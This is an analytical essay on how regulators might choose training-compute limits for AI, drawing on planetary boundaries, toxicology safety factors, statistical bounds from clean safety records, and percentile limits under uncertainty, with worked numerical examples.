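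The boundary is set above the Holocene value of about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide, a level that people had safely lived with but that the world had passed long before 2009. The framework permits departures from this baseline up to the point where evidence of danger begins. How close to that point is acceptable depends on how much risk a society will take, which the researchers acknowledge is a value judgment.

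Even when scientists know a threshold, they must still choose how far from it to set a limit. Aragonite, the mineral from which corals and many molluscs build their skeletons and shells, starts to dissolve when its saturation in seawater falls below 1. Its average saturation in surface water was 3.44 before industrialisation. Rockström and colleagues set the limit at 80 percent of that, about 2.75, a value they call subjective. They set it well above 1 because polar waters would become corrosive long before the global average fell that low, and corals would suffer even earlier.

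The zones differ greatly in width, as six of the original boundaries show.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | Zone of uncertainty | Global threshold, as judged in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | CO2 in the air | 350 ppm | 350–550 ppm | Several, in parts of the climate system |
| Ocean acidification | Aragonite saturation, share of pre-industrial level | 80% | 80–70% | Likely |
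| Freshwater use | Water consumed per year | 4,000 km³ | 4,000–6,000 km³ | Regional thresholds only |
| Land use | Share of ice-free land under crops | 15% | 15–20% | Unlikely |
| Phosphorus | Flow into the ocean, multiple of natural rate | 10 | 10–100 | Probable, timing very uncertain |
| Loss of species | Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 10–100 | Local and regional thresholds likely |

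The widest of these zones spans only a factor of ten, while the limits in the AI bans proposed so far differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

Researchers have revised the planetary boundaries framework several times. The CO2 boundary is still 350 ppm, but the limit on industrial nitrogen has risen from 35 to 62 million tonnes a year, and the freshwater limit now uses a different control variable. Humanity had crossed three boundaries by 2009, six according to *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023), and seven according to the 2025 assessment.

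The upper end of the zone has proved harder to defend than the lower end. Mongabay's *New study shows Earth may be past the safe operating space* (2023) quotes the 2023 researchers as writing that the line between increasing and high risk "cannot be sharply defined". They had no complete theory for identifying when one becomes the other. The boundary is at the lower end, so this doesn't invalidate it, but it means nobody can say how bad a given overshoot is.

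### The dispute over thresholds

Critics object that many of the processes have no global threshold for a boundary to stay clear of. In a 2012 review of the evidence, also titled *Planetary Boundaries*, the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental research organisation, found no planetary threshold for six of the nine: land use, species loss, nitrogen, freshwater, aerosols and chemical pollution. The journal *Nature* published a short version of the 2009 paper with an editorial that, Discover reports, called most of the exact values arbitrary.

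Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, criticized the limit of 10 extinctions per million species per year. Polynesian settlers wiped out so many species after reaching Hawaii that even the worldwide extinction rate, averaged over a decade, would have been exceptional. The three ecologists see no reason why those losses should have caused a global collapse. Their example tests a limit drawn from the past directly, by finding a time when the control variable was far above the limit and checking what happened. They also warn that a "safe operating space" encourages people to use up the room left below the limit.

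*A fundamental misrepresentation of the Planetary Boundaries framework* (Stockholm Resilience Centre, 2017) is a reply by three of the framework's main authors, released before the criticism appeared in print. They say they never claimed that species loss has a global tipping point. They assume that most of the nine processes have none, and they don't place boundaries at the thresholds that do exist. They include species loss because living things help regulate the climate and the water and nutrient cycles. On the criticism about using up the remaining room, they point out that their critics praise the international target of protecting 17 percent of land, which has the same weakness. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm answered in *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary* that they struggled to follow the distinctions between boundaries, tipping points and safe operating spaces.

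The 2009 paper does separate processes with a global threshold from those without one, but the critics have a point about the numbers. If harm increases gradually, the evidence can show that 100 extinctions are worse than 10, but not that the limit should be 10 instead of 5 or 20. That choice depends almost entirely on how much harm people will accept.

Compute limits face the same problem, because nobody has established whether dangerous capabilities appear suddenly or gradually as training compute grows. If they appear suddenly, a run slightly above the limit could be disastrous, so the regulator needs to set the limit well below the level at which they appear. If they appear gradually, exceeding the limit slightly adds only a little risk, and the exact limit matters less than whether developers comply with it.

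### How 10^25 and 10^24 followed existing models

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is meant to pick out the most advanced models, so it had to be near the compute that leading developers were using when lawmakers wrote the AI Act.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of training runs at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP. He assumed NVIDIA H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million, or about $104 million with an allowance for failed attempts. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a tenth as much. Clark thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. One of them was probably the French company Mistral, whose Mistral Large model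 he guessed was above 10^25 FLOP.

The leading developers could therefore reach the EU threshold, and most of them were just short of the American one. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably soon pass the EU threshold, which fits that prediction. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a threshold that equals the largest run when it is set will be a sixteenth of the largest run two years later.

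The EU's reasoning differs from Hansen's in that the Commission uses existing models to decide which models to examine, but the law doesn't treat them as evidence that 10^25 FLOP is safe or dangerous. A threshold like this can be well placed even if no one knows the level at which danger begins.

The proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP depends on a judgment about safety. Scher and colleagues drafted it at MIRI, and MIRI explains the figure by comparing it with two models whose parameters are public. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. The limit is therefore a quarter to a fifth of the compute used for models that were near the frontier. MIRI estimates that a run at the limit would cost about a million dollars, which agrees with Clark's prices.

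MIRI judged that the frontier models of the time couldn't yet bring about superintelligence or something comparable, which was the danger that concerned it. Some of those models had used far more compute than DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times the proposed limit, and the largest runs have probably passed a hundred times. A limit set at the highest level of compute that had proved harmless would have been much higher.

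MIRI chose a lower limit partly because frontier models seemed close to some dangerous capabilities, such as doing AI research without human help, and evaluators might have missed abilities the models already had. An agreement would also take one or two years to come into effect, and by then the same compute would produce more capable models. MIRI still calls the figure a gamble. It is betting that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement begins, which is why the draft also restricts research into better methods.

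The explanation mentions another possible aim of preventing any model more capable than those that already exist. Someone worried about job losses might prefer this aim, since even small improvements could matter. The past-conditions method suits it well because the best existing model defines the limit, so nobody has to estimate an onset level. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence, and the capability of the best existing model is only a stand-in for a danger point that could be much higher.

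### Testing the inference

The climate limits draw on cases of harm as well as cases of safety. AI developers have not produced a superintelligence, so the only cases available for the harm MIRI fears are models that didn't cause it. These cases put a lower bound on the level of compute or capability at which the harm would begin, but they don't provide an upper bound.

Even the floor may be too high, because a model can have abilities that nobody has drawn out. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP has caused no harm, and developers then discover a post-training technique that improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. Applied to the old model, the technique would make it perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers could also use it to get the old model's original performance from a new model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who had judged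 10^25 FLOP safe from the past record would therefore have to lower that figure to 10^24. Early reasoning models brought a gain of about that size on some tests.

MIRI lists further reasons why tests may miss abilities. Evaluators may fail to get the best performance out of a model, use tests that don't reflect real conditions, or examine a model alone when the danger comes from how it interacts with other systems.

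Harm can also arrive long after its cause. In one climate model used by Hansen and colleagues, a third of the warming from a change in greenhouse gases appeared within a few years and half within about 25 years, but three quarters took 250 years. They estimated that about 2°C of warming was still to come from gases already in the air in 2008. Someone who judged that year's carbon dioxide level of 385 ppm by its temperature would have greatly underestimated the effect. Climate scientists could calculate the delayed warming because they could measure how much more energy the planet absorbed than it emitted. AI researchers have no equivalent measurement for estimating the future harm from a model that has been public for a year and hasn't yet been used in an attack.

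A clean record can also end without warning. Scientists had not expected the hole that opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the years before it had looked like evidence of safety. The hole opened after chemicals built up in the air and combined with a type of cloud that forms only in extreme cold. Rockström and colleagues use the case as a textbook example of crossing a threshold.

Better algorithms also shrink the margin between the proposed ban and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP will match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months, or after about seven months if they improve tenfold a year. The margin could therefore disappear before the ban begins.

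### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple way to work out how much a clean record proves. Suppose each model has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the models are independent of one another. The chance that n models in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

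This is the *rule of three*. With 30 uneventful models, p could be as high as 3/30, or 10 percent (the exact figure is 9.5 percent). The probability of seeing 30 uneventful models in a row would be about 4 percent if the risk per model were 10 percent, and 74 percent if the risk were 1 percent.

A 10 percent chance of catastrophe is an enormous risk. If it applied to each of the next ten models, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65 percent. A regulator would need about 300 uneventful models to bring the upper bound down to 1 percent, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 percent. With so few cases, the record can narrow an existing range of probabilities, but it can't show that the risk is small.

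Treating the models as independent makes the upper bound too low. Developers copy each other's methods, train on much of the same text and release several versions of the same model. If 30 models amount to only six independent cases, the upper bound rises from about 10 percent to 39 percent.

The assumption that every model carries the same risk is even harder to defend. The next frontier model will probably use more compute than any model on the list, and newer methods. If a dangerous capability appears only above some level of compute, models below that level would be harmless however many there were, so adding smaller models to the list doesn't help much. Epoch AI counts at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP. If all of them had been harmless, including them would lower the bound to about 1.5 percent, but most of that evidence would come from models much smaller than the next one.

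The rule of three therefore supports a limit only for models like those already on the list. It gives a regulator some grounds for allowing another run of the same size with the same methods, but almost none for a run ten times larger. Hansen, by contrast, had evidence from periods when CO2 was higher than it is now.

### Silicon Boundaries

*Silicon Boundaries*, a joint project of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, applies the planetary framework to AI. Thomä and Caldecott launched it publicly with a report in 2026. It defines Silicon Boundaries as the thresholds beyond which AI and related technologies, including social media and robotics, contribute so much to societal instability that this outweighs their benefits.

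The launch report has more than thirty boundaries in nine categories: information integrity, social cohesion, political stability, economic participation, health, security, financial stability, rights and the environment. The current version has 45 boundaries. The security category includes AI-enabled cyberattacks and dual-use biological and chemical capabilities, which are the kind of harm that compute limits are meant to prevent. Most of the other boundaries concern how people use AI after its release, so a limit on training compute would affect them only indirectly.

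The boundaries don't have numbers yet. A chart in the launch report gives 1.5°C of warming as the limit for climate change and has question marks where the limit for AI would go. Its candidate measures for AI are screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group says it is now defining workable thresholds.

Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge several differences from climate. Scientists haven't settled how compute relates to social harm, and the relationship is less direct than the one between carbon and warming, because it depends on what people use AI for and how society responds. Computing also has large potential benefits, which a society could miss by using too little of it. Limits might need to be tighter for personal consumption than for healthcare. The current version adds that the boundaries can move and may differ between societies.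 Regulation, training and strong institutions could raise how much AI a society can absorb, and weak safeguards could lower it.

A planetary boundary is set at the safe end of a zone of uncertainty, whereas a Silicon Boundary is the point where harm begins to exceed benefit. A society that reaches a Silicon Boundary has therefore already lost everything it gained from the technology. A cautious limit would have to be lower, and deciding how much lower would require an estimate of the uncertainty around the boundary.

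Rockström and colleagues wrote that support for the 2°C limit combined projections of damage with value judgments and views about what was politically realistic. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group therefore overstates the contrast with AI when it describes 1.5°C and 2°C as relatively clear physical thresholds. Limits on AI's social effects would require similar judgments. Researchers would also have to choose a baseline, such as the level of public trust in a particular decade, and no period of recent history is as obvious a choice as the Holocene.

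## Safety buffers and how their size is chosen

Once a regulator has a reference level, such as the compute used for the largest model that has caused no harm, the next decision is how far below it to set the limit. The usual method is to divide the reference level by one factor for each thing that could make it misleading:

L = R / (B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ)

The limit is the reference level divided by a *safety buffer* for each named source of error. If the reference level is 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator allows a factor of 10 for better post-training and a factor of 3 for dangerous abilities that tests have missed, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

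Toxicologists have used this formula since the 1950s to turn the results of animal experiments into limits for people. They later worked out how much protection it gives and what happens when a regulator combines several cautious factors.

### Dividing by 100

A toxicologist gives groups of animals different daily doses of a chemical to find the highest dose that causes no observed harm. Suppose that dose is 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A regulator divides it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people may be more sensitive than others, which gives a limit of 1 milligram per kilogram a day. If the animals received the chemical for only a small part of their lives, the regulator may divide by another 10, which lowers the limit to 0.1.

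The factor of 10 is an upper bound, according to *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (WHO/IPCS, 2017), which an international group of experts wrote for the chemical safety programme of the World Health Organization and its partners. In most cases people are less than ten times as sensitive as rats.

The figure of 100 is older than its division into two factors of 10. Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed it in 1954, and *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* describes their choice as arbitrary. In 1957 a joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies also called the figure arbitrary, but thought it gave an adequate margin when there was no evidence to the contrary. The committee expected it to cover differences between species, the fact that far more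 people are exposed than animals are tested, the wider range of illnesses among people, errors in estimating how much people consume, and chemicals that strengthen one another's effects. Regulators only later interpreted 100 as 10 for differences between species and 10 for differences among people, according to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in its *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*. The total stayed at 100, although these two factors cover fewer things than the committee had listed.

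Splitting the factor is still useful because scientists can replace one part when they have measurements for a particular chemical. For chemicals that build up in the body, for example, EFSA uses the amount stored in the body instead of the amount eaten. That already accounts for differences in how species absorb and excrete the chemical, so EFSA drops that part of the species factor.

### Replacing the tens with distributions

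WHO/IPCS objects that nobody has specified how much protection the traditional factors should give, separately or together. Chiu and Slob (2015), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects*, start by defining that protection. The regulator chooses an effect (such as a 5 percent change in body weight), the share of people who may suffer it (such as 1 percent), and how confident to be that the limit will keep the harm to that level.

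Chiu and Slob then replace each fixed factor with a distribution, a range of possible values with a probability for each part of the range. They estimate the dose that causes the chosen effect in animals, with a margin of error. They convert this to a dose for a typical person by adjusting for body size and allowing for the chance that people are more or less sensitive to the chemical than the animals are. Their distribution for this difference in sensitivity has a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of about 3.

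Next they estimate how much smaller a dose causes the same effect in the most sensitive 1 percent of people. WHO/IPCS gives a 90 percent range of 2.2 to 42 for this factor. The traditional factor of 10 for differences between people is near the middle of that range, so on its own it would be too small for about half of all chemicals. A computer draws a random value from each distribution, combines the values and repeats this millions of times. The regulator takes the limit from the low end of the results.

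In one of Chiu and Slob's examples, it took between 5.6 and 11 milligrams per kilogram a day to change the body weight of rats by 5 percent. For the most sensitive 1 percent of people, the equivalent dose was between 0.031 and 1.4 milligrams per kilogram, a 45-fold range. The probabilistic limit, set with 95 percent confidence, would be 0.031. The traditional limit, the lower rat dose divided by 100, would be 0.056, almost twice as high. *Integration of mechanistic and repeat dose toxicity data* reports a similar difference for HFPO-DA, an industrial chemical, with a limit of 0.001 milligrams from fixed factors and 0.0005 from the probabilistic method. The US Environmental Protection Agency has not yet made a probabilistic method part of its rules.

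A twofold difference is small next to the uncertainty in the dose itself, but the traditional method gives uneven protection. WHO/IPCS calculated, for 16 typical cases, how confident a regulator could be that the traditional limit would harm at most 1 percent of people. With two factors of 10, confidence ranged from 76 to 94 percent. With a third factor of 10 for short studies, it ranged from 94 to 99 percent. Regulators who followed the same rule therefore accepted quite different risks without intending to.

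### Multiplying and combining errors

Confidence rises with the number of safety factors because each one covers a bad case, and multiplying them covers all the bad cases happening together. Suppose three errors could each make a limit ten times too high. Dividing the limit by 10 for each error gives a total safety factor of 1,000. If the errors are independent and each has a 5 percent chance of being that large, the chance that all three are that large is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

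WHO/IPCS uses a different rule for independent errors. It takes the logarithm of each factor, squares the logarithms, adds them and takes the square root of the sum:

log B = √[(log B₁)² + (log B₂)² + (log B₃)²]

The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1, so the sum is 3 and the combined factor is 10^√3, or about 54. This factor gives 95 percent protection against the total error, just as each factor of 10 does against its own error. It can be much smaller than 1,000 because a large error in one place usually coincides with smaller or opposite errors elsewhere.

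Multiplying three tenfold safety factors lowers a reference level of 10^26 FLOP to a limit of 10^23 FLOP. Combining them by taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms gives a limit of about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The gap widens as a regulator adds factors. With five tenfold factors, the buffer is 100,000 under the first method and about 170 under the second.

In one example, WHO/IPCS compares two ways of combining four uncertain quantities to estimate the dose that would harm 1 percent of people. Multiplying all the worst values, and then all the best ones, gave a range of 0.14 to 328, or more than 2,000-fold. Combining the same uncertainties probabilistically gave 0.81 to 59, or about 73-fold. The lower bound, which a regulator would use as the limit, was more than five times as high with the second method.

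The figure of 54 is correct only if each error is as likely to make the limit too low as too high. Some errors in AI go mostly one way, since new post-training methods rarely make models less capable. Suppose there are three gains, each with a middle estimate of threefold and a bad case of tenfold. A regulator should first divide by 3 for each gain, then apply the square-root rule to the remaining uncertainty, which is 10/3 or about 3.3 for each. The combined divisor is 27 × 8.05, or about 217. Chiu and Slob similarly separate an *adjustment*, which corrects for a difference that scientists expect, from the uncertainty about its size. Dividing by ten for gains that developers have already achieved is an adjustment and provides no buffer.

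### When independence fails

Errors are independent if knowing the true size of one doesn't help in estimating the others. WHO/IPCS considers independence a reasonable assumption for its toxicology factors. Knowing how much rats differ from people, for example, doesn't help much in estimating how much people differ from one another.

The assumption that these errors are independent is harder to defend for AI. A new post-training technique that revealed dangerous abilities in old models would also raise the gains developers get from post-training, so the buffers for missed abilities and for later post-training would both turn out to be too small.

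To allow for correlation between errors, the regulator adds 2 × ρ × log B₁ × log B₂ to the sum under the square root for each pair of errors, where ρ is the correlation between them. With three tenfold factors and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined factor rises from 54 to about 280. With a correlation of 1 it is 1,000, the same as multiplying the three factors. Multiplication is therefore the right rule when one cause would make every error large at once.

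The distributions themselves may also be wrong. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that a default factor has to be larger to cover the same share of chemicals when scientists are unsure how much chemicals differ. Toxicologists can at least estimate those differences from experience. Chiu and Slob's distribution for differences between people draws on 63 sets of human data. AI researchers have no comparable collection of dangerous capabilities with known onset levels, so their distributions would rest mainly on judgment.

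### A buffer for later post-training

Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should reflect what models can do after post-training. A regulator who sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP should believe that no existing model below it is dangerous, even with the best current post-training. But developers may invent better techniques and apply them to models of the same size. To allow for this, they suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so", which would lower the threshold to about 10^25 FLOP.

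They expected the gains from post-training to stay limited. They thought it was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth, and some techniques worked better on larger models. Yet the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models used up the whole buffer on some tests. A regulator who had adopted that buffer would now need to add another to keep the same protection against future techniques.

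How much a large buffer burdens developers depends on what they can do after crossing the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safety measures for models above a compute threshold, provided that developers can drop the measures if they prove unnecessary. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing 10^25 FLOP. Similarly, a toxicologist can replace a default factor with measurements for a specific chemical. With a ban, the regulator can't correct an excessive buffer this way.

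### Intervals between tests in company policies

AI companies have used buffers to decide how often to test their models. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the tests would give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it might become dangerous.

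Suppose a model's test result falls just short of triggering the alarm. By the next test, its effective compute could be four times as high. With a sixfold buffer, it could then grow only another 1.5-fold (6/4) before reaching the danger point. In a 90-day training run on a fixed number of chips, the last 1.5-fold increase in compute takes 30 days. If the danger point came at the end of such a run, Anthropic would have about a month to finish the tests, study the results and decide whether to stop.

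The October 2024 version kept the fourfold interval but allowed up to six months of post-training improvements between full assessments. Staff had to forecast informally how much the test results would improve before the next round, which replaced the fixed sixfold buffer. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, while Google DeepMind aimed in May 2024 to test after every sixfold increase. The companies were looking for similar dangers, so the different intervals probably reflect judgment more than measurement.

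Later versions rely less on fixed ratios. OpenAI's April 2025 revision ties testing mainly to releases, but also covers updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. To set one, the company has to judge how fast its models will improve.

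Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 centres on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safeguards. A written assessment can include more evidence than a ratio of effective compute, which outsiders could hardly check. But a fixed ratio committed the company in advance to testing at a set point, and early warning is less useful if the company may keep developing the model without adequate safeguards.

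### What a buffer has to cover

A buffer between tests has to allow for growth before the next test, for capability that the last test missed, and for the time needed to respond. The company's own schedule determines the growth between tests. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, a response that takes t years requires a buffer factor of g^t. For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, g is 12. A two-month response then requires a factor of about 1.5, and a six-month response about 3.5.

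The company should multiply the factors for growth and response time because it expects both. The square-root rule applies only to errors that may turn out large or small, such as missed capability. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer had no room for missed capability if the company needed the remaining factor of 1.5, after fourfold growth, to respond. If the tests underestimate a model by the equivalent of a threefold increase in compute, the buffer would have to be 4 × 1.5 × 3 = 18, or about 42 with a six-month response.

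The company could reduce the buffer by testing more often. If it tested after every doubling, the buffer would fall from 18 to 9. But more frequent testing wouldn't reduce the factor for missed capability if evaluators kept using the same tests.

### The risk behind a fixed factor

A regulator who divides a limit by ten still doesn't know how much risk remains. Chiu and Slob point out that when people's exposure is above a traditional limit, a regulator can say only that harm can't be ruled out, and therefore can't weigh the cost of reducing exposure against the benefit to health. Likewise, a government that lowered an AI limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would give up whatever benefits the larger models offered without knowing whether it had cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth or by nine tenths. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar doubt about whether the capability thresholds that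 companies have adopted keep risk at an acceptable level.

Defenders of fixed factors can argue that they are practical. *G × E interactions as a basis for toxicological uncertainty* notes that regulators can apply them without further research on a chemical, though the result may be too strict or too lenient for it. *The Future of Uncertainty Factors With In Vitro Studies Using Human Cells* rejects the charge that the factors are arbitrary, quoting a maxim that an educated mind accepts the precision the subject allows. The maxim is a good defence of round numbers, but it doesn't explain why a regulator should leave the accepted risk unstated.

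A better argument for fixed factors, such as a factor of ten written into a statute, is that companies can't easily manipulate them. Koessler and colleagues warn that rules based on risk estimates give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A developer that wants to train a larger model could change a few assumptions in its risk calculation, and outsiders would struggle to prove those assumptions wrong.

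In toxicology, a study with few animals is more likely to miss harm, so it tends to give a higher "harmless" dose as the reference level, and therefore a higher limit. A weak test of an AI model would have the same effect, because if it missed a danger, the regulator would conclude that the model's level of compute was safe. Toxicologists can avoid rewarding poor studies by fitting a curve to all the results and starting from the low end of its margin of error. Having less data widens the margin and lowers the limit. An AI regulator could similarly require a larger buffer when evaluators had little time or limited access to the model.

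Regulators can also use a fixed factor and still state the risk they accept. They would calculate the factor once from probability distributions, put it in the rule, and publish the assumptions and level of confidence behind it. Developers would then have a single number to follow, and critics could challenge the assumptions. For AI, the level of confidence would depend heavily on expert judgment, so regulators should also show how much the factor changes depending on which experts' estimates they use.

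## Giving a range and choosing a point in it

A regulator can also set a *percentile limit*. The regulator estimates how likely the onset level is to lie at each amount of training compute, decides what chance of setting the limit too high is acceptable, and sets the limit at the corresponding amount. If the limit is at the 5th percentile, there is a 5 percent chance that the dangerous capability already appears below it. Planetary boundaries are similarly set at the safe end of a zone of uncertainty, but a percentile limit comes with a stated probability, as carbon budgets do.

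### A running example

Plausible onset levels span many orders of magnitude, so it is easier to work with exponents. This example assumes that the base-10 logarithm of the onset level for some capability follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The assumption only makes the arithmetic concrete, and nobody has the data to make a good estimate.

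Under this assumption, the onset level is as likely to be below 10^27 FLOP as above it. There is about a two-thirds chance that it lies within 1.5 orders of magnitude of 10^27 in either direction, which is a thousandfold range. Any percentile follows from

log₁₀ L = 27 + 1.5z

where L is the limit and z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the chosen percentile. For the 5th percentile z is −1.645, so the exponent is 24.53 and the limit is about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The 20th percentile is about 5.5 × 10^25 and the 1st about 3.2 × 10^23.

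The spread matters as much as the central guess. With a standard deviation of 1, the 5th percentile rises to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and with a standard deviation of 2 it falls to 5.1 × 10^23. Two people who agree on the most likely onset level can therefore have 5th percentiles that differ by a factor of 44. A regulator who asks experts only for their best guess doesn't have enough information to set a percentile limit.

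### Choosing the percentile from costs

The acceptable chance of error depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a limit one order of magnitude too low deprives society of one unit of benefit, and a limit one order of magnitude too high causes k units of expected harm. Suppose also that both losses grow in proportion to the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

Now raise the limit by a tiny step. Let F be the probability that the onset level is already below the limit. In that case the step makes an existing error worse and adds k times the step to the cost. With probability 1 − F the onset level is higher, and the step saves one times its size. Raising the limit is worthwhile until the expected loss equals the expected saving:

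kF = 1 − F, which gives F = 1/(1 + k)

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the best limit is the median. If an error on the high side is 19 times as bad, the best limit is the 5th percentile. Shops can use the same rule to decide how much stock to order when running out costs more than having some left over.

| Cost of too high relative to too low (k) | Best percentile | Limit, standard deviation 1 | Limit, standard deviation 1.5 | Limit, standard deviation 2 |
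|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| 4 | 20th | 1.4 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 19 | 5th | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| 99 | 1st | 4.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^22 |
| 999 | 0.1th | 8.1 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 6.6 × 10^20 |

We can also use the rule in reverse, to find the ratio k that would justify a proposed limit. In the running example, the onset level has a 2.3 percent chance of being below 10^24 FLOP, so the ban that Scher and colleagues propose at that level would be the best choice if k were about 43. The ban at 10^25 FLOP proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues corresponds to a k of about 10, and the two proposed bans at 10^27 FLOP correspond to a k of 1.

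None of these proposals uses the distribution assumed here. Someone who favours 10^27 may think that danger begins at a much higher level, or may rely on the licences that both of those plans require above 10^25. But the calculation separates disagreement about where danger begins from disagreement about how much the forgone benefits are worth, which a single number does not. Two negotiators can agree on the first and still want different limits because they disagree on the second.

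The assumption of proportional losses is a weakness. The benefits of moving from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP may be quite different from those of moving from 10^27 to 10^28. Harm may also jump at the onset level instead of growing gradually beyond it.

### The cliff in the fog

MIRI defends its limit of 10^24 FLOP by comparing AI development to driving in fog. A driver who knows there is a cliff ahead but has almost no idea how far away it is should slam on the brakes.

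The cost rule supports part of this argument. Whenever k is greater than 1, the best percentile is below the median, so thicker fog (a larger standard deviation) lowers the limit. If k were 1, the limit would stay at the median however thick the fog became. The argument therefore depends on the fall being much worse than the delay, which is obviously true for a driver because stopping delays the driver by a few minutes.

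A cliff also calls for a different cost formula, since going one metre over the edge is as bad as going a kilometre over. Let D be the fixed cost of crossing the onset level, measured in units of the benefit from one more order of magnitude of compute. Let f be the probability density at the limit, meaning the chance per order of magnitude that the onset level lies right there. The regulator should then stop raising the limit when

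D × f = 1 − F

In the running example, a D of 19 gives a limit of about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, lower than the 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP that proportional costs give. A D of 1,000 gives about 10^22 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is the best choice if D is about 27.

Anyone who fears human extinction would presumably rate it as far worse than 27 times the benefit of a tenfold larger training run. On the distribution assumed here, such a person should want a lower limit than MIRI's. The limit keeps falling as D rises, and the fog argument gives no point at which to stop lowering it. MIRI stops where it does because it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially increase catastrophic risk. Its figure therefore includes a judgment about benefits that the driving analogy leaves out.

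The opposing case is that these benefits are large. In the running example, there is a 75 percent chance that the onset level is above 10^26 FLOP, in which case a limit of 10^24 would be more than a hundred times lower than necessary. If larger models would speed up medical research, some people who might have lived would die during the delay. Similarly, a driver with a critically ill passenger has a reason to keep moving, slowly, through the fog, even though going over the cliff would be just as bad.

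MIRI's draft reduces this loss by letting people keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so society would lose only future improvements. The governing body could also change the thresholds, so a limit that proves too low can be raised later. By contrast, MIRI thinks it may be impossible to contain a dangerous AI once someone has built it. That difference supports a high value of k, but delay would still cause some loss.

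The analogy also fits poorly because a driver who brakes stops on ground that has already held the car, while MIRI's limit is far below the compute of today's largest models, which is closer to reversing. MIRI has reasons to set the limit that low, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach dangerous capabilities, and tests may have missed dangerous abilities in existing models. The weight of the second reason can be calculated.

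### Updating on models that proved harmless

Suppose developers have trained models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and these models truly lack the capability. The onset level must then be higher than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator deletes the part of the distribution below that figure, which held 42 percent of the probability in the running example, and scales up the rest to total 100 percent.

The 5th percentile rises about 190-fold, from 3.4 × 10^24 to about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This shift is larger than the 44-fold difference between standard deviations of 1 and 2, and it depends on a single finding about a few models.

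The new limit is only about 1.3 times the compute of the harmless models, so a cautious regulator who fully trusted the finding would allow a slightly larger run, test the result, recalculate and allow another. If each new limit has a 5 percent chance of being above the onset level, and developers use all the room they are given, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one run will have crossed it after ten rounds. But with small steps, the run that crosses the onset level exceeds it only slightly, which helps if harm grows gradually.

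The calculation changes quickly once the tests might be wrong. Let m be the probability that evaluators would miss the capability in a model that has it. The regulator then multiplies the probability below 5 × 10^26 FLOP by m, rather than deleting it, and rescales all the probabilities to total 100 percent.

| Chance that tests would miss the capability (m) | New 5th percentile (FLOP) |
|---|---|
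| 0 | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| 10% | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 20% | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 7.6 × 10^24 |
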